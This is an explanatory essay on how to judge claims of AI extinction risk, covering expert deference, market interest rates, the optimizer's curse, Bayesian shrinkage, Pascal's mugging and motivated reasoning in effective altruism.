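Alexander rejected Velikovsky's theories by deferring to archaeologists, and most of us similarly defer to experts about vaccines and bridges. Experts have seen more of the evidence and are harder to fool. Archaeologists also have many sites on which to test a theory, and they broadly agree. Alexander similarly defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, because so many turn out to be wrong that it is safer to wait until others have repeated and reviewed them.

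There is no such process for human extinction, and surveys of AI researchers show no consensus to adopt. The researchers know how to build AI systems, but they don't necessarily know how governments, companies and criminals will use them, or whether people will keep control. Many also earn their living from the technology. It is not obvious which way that would bias them, because a company might want its product to seem harmless, or so powerful that investors cannot ignore it.

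Yudkowsky also argues that an invention arrives when the best-informed people can make it, so the average expert's knowledge is a poor guide to the date. Deferring only to people inside the leading companies is difficult too, because outsiders cannot easily tell which insider to believe. Yudkowsky himself says that if someone could predict the timing correctly, nobody else would know to listen to her.

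These are good reasons not to take any single figure from the experts, but they don't justify ignoring the danger altogether. Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Someone who distrusts every argument about AI and simply copies the people who study it will therefore end up with a credence well above zero, which may be enough to justify research that costs little. She also has to defer only about the probability and can decide for herself how much to spend on reducing it, just as a town can rely on engineers to estimate how likely its bridge is to collapse and still decide how much to pay for a stronger one.

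### Would prices reveal a coming catastrophe?

Financial markets seem to offer a way around these problems. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to think for themselves, and prices combine the judgements of millions of them. If investors expected the world to end, they would have less reason to save, and lenders would demand higher interest because they might not be alive to be repaid. In a simple model, each 1% of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to interest rates after inflation. If long-term rates stay low, the argument goes, the people with most at stake do not believe the warnings.

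This would be a strong objection to someone who thought extinction almost certain within a few years. A 50% chance within ten years should add about 7 percentage points to interest rates, which would be hard to miss. A 10% chance over the same period should add only about one point. If the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050 referred entirely to extinction, it would add less than a tenth of a point. Rates change by more than that whenever investors revise their expectations about growth or government borrowing. Faster growth from AI would also push rates up, so even a large rise would not show that investors feared extinction.

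Share prices are even less informative. An investor who sees a 10% chance of extinction can sensibly buy shares in AI companies, because the shares pay off in the other 90% of cases. If extinction happens, cash would be as worthless to her as the shares.

Markets usually correct a mistaken price because someone can profit from the mistake, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. An investor who expects extinction could borrow money and spend it while she can, but banks will lend her only so much, and if she is wrong she has to pay it back. Markets can also miss a disaster that traders could have made a fortune from, as they did with the coronavirus in early February 2020.

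## How to keep the appeal of a cause from distorting judgement

Financial markets are unlikely to correct a mistaken forecast of extinction, so people who work to prevent extinction need other ways of finding their mistakes. They probably have more mistakes to find than people with modest causes do, because estimates of enormous stakes come from multiplying one guess by another, and events rarely show which guess was wrong. The people making the estimates also tend to care a great deal about the answer.

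### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a donor is choosing between three charities, none of which does any good. She doesn't know this, so she estimates the value of each. Her estimates are too high as often as they are too low, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 1. She gives to the charity with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so on average she expects a value of 0.85 from a charity that does no good.

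Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, used this example to show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if none of their estimates is biased, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. With 30 options instead of three, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It is smaller when some options really are much better than others, which still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures. People can make the same mistake without formal calculations, since informal comparisons of charities also involve uncertainty and a search for the best (Coverage Critic, 2019).

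The curse is worst for causes with huge claimed stakes, because their estimates are the noisiest. Suppose the donor compares ten well-studied charities, whose estimates have a standard error of 1, with ten speculative ones, whose estimates have a standard error of 10, and again none of them does any good. The highest estimate will average about 15, and more than 99% of the time it will belong to a speculative charity, so a donor who goes by the highest estimate will usually choose a cause she knows little about.

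### How far to discount a large claim

The usual remedy, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to move each estimate towards what you expected before you made it, and to move noisier estimates further. Smith and Winkler recommended a version of it, and a second team did so a year later. A member of that second team recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that hardly anyone cited the team's paper.

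Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the case to donors in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He gives the example of a website that rates each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. On this formula, three five-star reviews produce a rating of only 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. For charities, he used a formula that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had worked out for him:

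revised estimate = prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

The prior describes what you expected before seeing the estimate, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Suppose that the donor's experience of trying to do good gives her a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then tells her about an action worth 100, and she thinks the estimate has a standard error of 3. Her revised estimate is:

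0 + [1 ÷ (1 + 9)] × (100 − 0) = 10

She has discounted the claim by 90%, but her estimate of 10 is still extraordinary. On her prior, the chance that an action is worth that much is less than one in 10^23. If she is right about both the prior and the errors, she should also hardly ever see a claim of 100. So when she does see one, she has good reason to wonder whether she has misjudged the prior or the errors.

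Karnofsky applied the same formula to Pascal's mugging, but assumed that the error grows with the claim. If someone promises X and the standard error is also X, the revised estimate is X/(X² + 1). A promise of 100 is then worth about 0.01, and a promise of a million is worth about a millionth. This would get rid of the mugger, but it depends on the bell curves. The table shows what happens to the claim of 100 if the prior, the errors or both follow a fat-tailed Cauchy distribution, with widths of 1 and 3 in place of the standard deviations:

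| | Thin-tailed errors | Fat-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed prior | 10 | 0.02 |
| Fat-tailed prior | 99.8 | 25 |

A claim of 100 must come from a very unusual action or a very unusual mistake. If only the prior has a fat tail, unusual actions are much more common than unusual mistakes, so the donor should accept the claim almost in full. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) gives the general rule for this case, which is that larger claims need smaller corrections. If only the errors have a fat tail, she should dismiss the claim. If both the prior and the errors have fat tails, there is about a one in four chance that the action is worth around 100.

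Shrinkage can handle exceptional cases badly, as it did with the baseball player Roberto Clemente. After his first 45 at-bats of 1970, he was batting 0.400, while the average for a group of 18 players was 0.265. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) explains that the standard formula, which shrinks every player's figure by the same proportion, predicted 0.290 for the rest of the season. He hit 0.346, so the raw figure was 0.054 too high and the shrunken one was 0.056 too low. Shrinkage still predicted better than the raw averages for the group as a whole, and using a fat-tailed prior reduced the error by up to another 7%.

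*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Meta, using 167 online experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. Standard shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat results by 12%, compared with 21% for a method that shrinks extreme results less. The second method would lower the donor's claim of 100 only to 99.6.

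Shrinkage therefore works well when there are many similar cases and the results come soon. Someone judging a claim about human extinction has no such record, so she has to guess which row and column of the table apply. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but denied that a bell curve is the right prior for the mugger, even on a logarithmic scale. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky later used medians because very fat tails made the averages unrealistically high. But a median ignores how bad the worst outcomes are, and the argument for preventing them depends on their severity.

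Defenders of work on existential risk objected that some projects with enormous stakes are plainly reasonable. For example, a one in a million chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a given century and kill ten billion people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million on a search that ruled out an imminent impact. If people could have deflected any asteroid it found, the search cost about $10,000 per expected life saved. Karnofsky replied that he was criticizing charities that had little to offer except the size of the stakes, and had never meant to rule out work like the asteroid search.

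Extra evidence can justify less shrinkage. In a follow-up post, GiveWell recommended examining a charity from several angles. If nine independent estimates, each with a standard error of 3, all came to 100, the error variance of their average would fall from 9 to 1, and the revised estimate would rise from 10 to 50. Nine estimates that rely on the same assumption about AI would not have this effect.

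People can also misjudge the tiny probabilities themselves. In a dialogue in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), half of all muggers have a one in 10^16 chance of being honest and the other half have a one in 10^20 chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. If he takes a mugger for one of the more honest kind, he overestimates the chance by a factor of about two on average. He should therefore refuse an offer that seems worth 1.5 times as much as his wallet, but accept one that seems worth 100 times as much. If he takes the mugger for one of the less honest kind, he underestimates the chance by a factor of about 5,000. Allowing for error can thus make an absurd offer more attractive. Even when it makes the offer less attractive, the discount is finite, so the mugger can always offset it by promising more.

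### Wanting a particular answer

Shrinkage cannot correct for a person who favours the same conclusion at every step. In the 1990s, a consultant analysed the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. The company paid well and never asked for a particular result. Rereading the analysis years later, the consultant found that nearly every choice in it slightly favoured the device. Nobody had noticed, because each choice was reasonable on its own. But ten choices that each make a device look 10% better will together make it look 2.6 times as good.

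Motivated reasoning means looking harder for reasons to believe what you would like to be true. Huge stakes make it easier, because someone who finds a weakness in her favourite project can tell herself that even a small chance of saving humanity outweighs it, and stop looking for others.

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and AI risk is one of its main causes. Some of its own members suspect that motivated reasoning is common in it, since people join with strong convictions and rarely find out whether they were right. They have pointed to cases like these:

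- 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, took credit for some important career changes. A researcher at one of the movement's main funders then asked some of the people involved what they would have done without the advice, and several gave the organisation much less credit than it had claimed.
- Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, assumed that only 5% of its donors would drop out each year. That proved too optimistic.
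- ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, published an estimate of its own cost-effectiveness. An outside reviewer came up with a noticeably lower figure, though still a high one.
- Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, quickly became popular in the movement. A critic then examined several of its original recommendations and could not agree with any of them.

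These cases are good evidence that early estimates tend to be too high, but weaker evidence that bias is the reason. The people who collected them were looking for signs of bias, and there are counterexamples. The Center for Applied Rationality, for instance, concluded that its early courses had little effect and abandoned much of the material. The optimizer's curse would also produce the same pattern without any bias. Projects attract attention partly because their first estimates look good, so later checks should usually lower those estimates even if everyone involved is honest.

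Motives also affect which arguments the public hears. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to write careful essays about it, and donors will pay her to do so. Most people who read those essays and are unconvinced go back to their own work. Those who do write rebuttals are often angry with the movement, which can make their writing hostile or careless. A newcomer might therefore find the warnings better argued than the replies even if the warnings were false. AI companies have a financial reason to fund better replies, which could make the replies more convincing than the warnings without reducing the danger.

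### When one cause is best at everything

*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, begins with a man named Oliver arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

This would be a remarkable coincidence. The best option on one measure is rarely the best on another, even when the two measures are correlated. Fast serves help tennis players win, yet the fastest server is not the best player. With only two options and a correlation of 0.5, the same option will be best on both measures about two times in three. The more options there are, the less likely this becomes, unless the correlation is almost perfect or a few options are far better than the rest. Oliver probably likes opera and looked for reasons to support it.

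Lewis finds the same pattern among effective altruists. Some people become convinced that the far future matters more than anything else, then conclude that the charity they already supported is also the best way to improve it. Others keep the career they had and find new reasons for it. Lewis, a doctor, suspects that he did this himself. He couldn't think of good examples among people who already worked on the far future, and suggests that his own bias may be one reason. A hypothetical example is a programmer who has always wanted to build advanced AI and concludes that joining a leading AI company is also the best way to make AI safe.

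Someone like Oliver may still be right. Lewis recommends listening to Oliver's arguments while allowing for his enthusiasm. Lewis is much less suspicious of modest claims, such as that the opera does some good for human welfare, which would not be surprising. One way to tell bias from expertise is to look at which subject people learned about first. If those who encountered the opera first usually favour it, and those who studied human welfare first usually don't, then at least one group is probably holding on to its initial view.

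Yudkowsky describes how admiration can spread from one claim to many, which he calls an affective death spiral. People who like one thing about a cause find it easier to believe other good things about it, and each new belief makes them like it more. If each claim someone accepts leads her to accept half a further claim on average, she ends up with two claims for each one she started with. If each leads to 0.9 further claims, she ends up with ten, and at one or more there is no limit. She may start by believing that AI is dangerous and go on to believe that a particular institute is brilliant, that its policies would work, and that its critics are fools.

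Yudkowsky advises treating each of these as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. He warns against simply collecting faults until the admiration wears off, since some things deserve admiration.

### What outside critics say

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, makes the harsher accusation that the movement's leaders cared most about AI from the start and used poverty relief to attract recruits. Weiss-Blatt draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and quotes many of the leaders. In 2015, Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI charities, himself included, thought "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces." Gleiberman also sees a conflict of interest, because much of the money for AI safety goes to members of the movement, while money for malaria nets helps strangers in poor countries.

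Some of the posts Weiss-Blatt quotes support a more innocent explanation. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in 2012 that new members tend to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often find them convincing. A 2019 guide advised members to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled.

The quotations are strong evidence that some leaders played down what they thought was most important. They are weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because people who were right about the danger and people who had talked themselves into believing in it would have had the same reason to begin with malaria nets. But the quotations matter to someone who joined because of the nets and later came to fear AI. She should be somewhat less confident in her conclusion, because she heard the case from people she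 already trusted, in an order that others may have chosen to persuade her.

### Looking away

People can also avoid a cause because they don't want its claims to be true. Gowers admits that part of him had "actively" resisted thinking about extinction from AI, because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities it might bring. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it.

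He had done this before with Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it and went on eating meat. He put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the same reason. When another mathematician gave him a copy, he finished it within a day and thought it was better than he had expected. He realised that his arguments against the danger from AI had been the first ones that come to mind, and that people who knew the subject had answered them long ago.

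This bias is harder to spot than an enthusiast's, because someone who avoids a subject leaves no flawed calculation for others to check. It can also look like the sensible policy of not acting on strange arguments you can't judge. To tell the bias from the policy, Gowers could have asked himself whether he would have read the book if accepting its conclusion would not have obliged him to do anything. As a mathematician who enjoys hard arguments, he probably would have.

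### Checks for particular errors

Someone who wants a cause to win can raise their estimate of the risk until it does, and someone who dreads the cause can lower theirs. It helps to work out the break-even probability and write it down before looking at any forecasts. For example, spending 1% of American GDP a year for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. If you expect the money to remove a tenth of the risk, the risk has to be at least 0.85%. Nobody seems to have tested whether this method improves decisions about catastrophes. An enthusiast could also still exaggerate the tenth, so it would be better to let somebody else choose that figure.

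Applying the argument for your cause to its rivals can catch suspicious convergence. If "even a small chance of helping" is reason enough to fund AI safety research, it is also reason enough to fund asteroid defence, so it can't be a reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, a small chance that a project prevents extinction should not count for more than an equal chance that it causes extinction. One person who assesses AI projects for funding reported that they usually seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good.

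Some experimental evidence supports this check. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies that pointed in opposite directions. Students who were told to be as objective as possible still judged the studies in favour of their own side. This bias did not appear among students who were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been reversed. The experiment tested how people judge evidence, so it is less clear that the method would help them choose between causes.

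A believer caught in a death spiral can treat every event as confirmation. She can guard against this by writing down in advance what would change her mind, and by how much. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and would raise it to 20% if an AI system escaped its developers' control in the coming year. If she gives that a 30% chance, then a year without an escape should lower her estimate to:

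(0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 5.7%

If she can't imagine lowering it that far, she should not plan to raise it to 20% either. The arithmetic is certain, but people who write such numbers down may not stick to them.

People who doubt a cause have little reason to spend months examining it, so careful sceptics are scarce, and those who believe in the cause may have to pay them. If there is a 10% chance that a critic will find a flaw serious enough to stop a worthless $10 million project, hiring her is worth up to $1 million. She should get the same fee whatever she concludes, and it helps if she doesn't depend on the movement for her next job. Outside reviewers of ALLFED and Giving Green found problems that supporters had missed, but we can't tell from a handful of cases how often criticism improves decisions.

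No calculation of this kind should override ordinary rules against lying, stealing and hurting people. On Bostrom's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, 10^16, a fraud with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 expected lives. People could use such a calculation to justify almost anything, and it is most likely to be wrong when the person doing it already wants to commit the fraud. The victims would certainly lose money, but the benefit might not exist. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud after stealing $10 billion from customers and investors. His conviction doesn't establish whether he justified it to himself this way. Keeping to the rules would forgo a real benefit in the rare case where such a calculation was correct, but nobody can reliably recognise that case.

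Ordinary morality also limits how much a person has to give up for strangers, though philosophers disagree about where the limit lies. Someone who thinks a 30% estimate would oblige her to abandon her work and family has a strong reason not to make one. If she decides beforehand how much she is willing to do, perhaps a tenth of her income or a few hours a week, she can read the book without risking her work and family.
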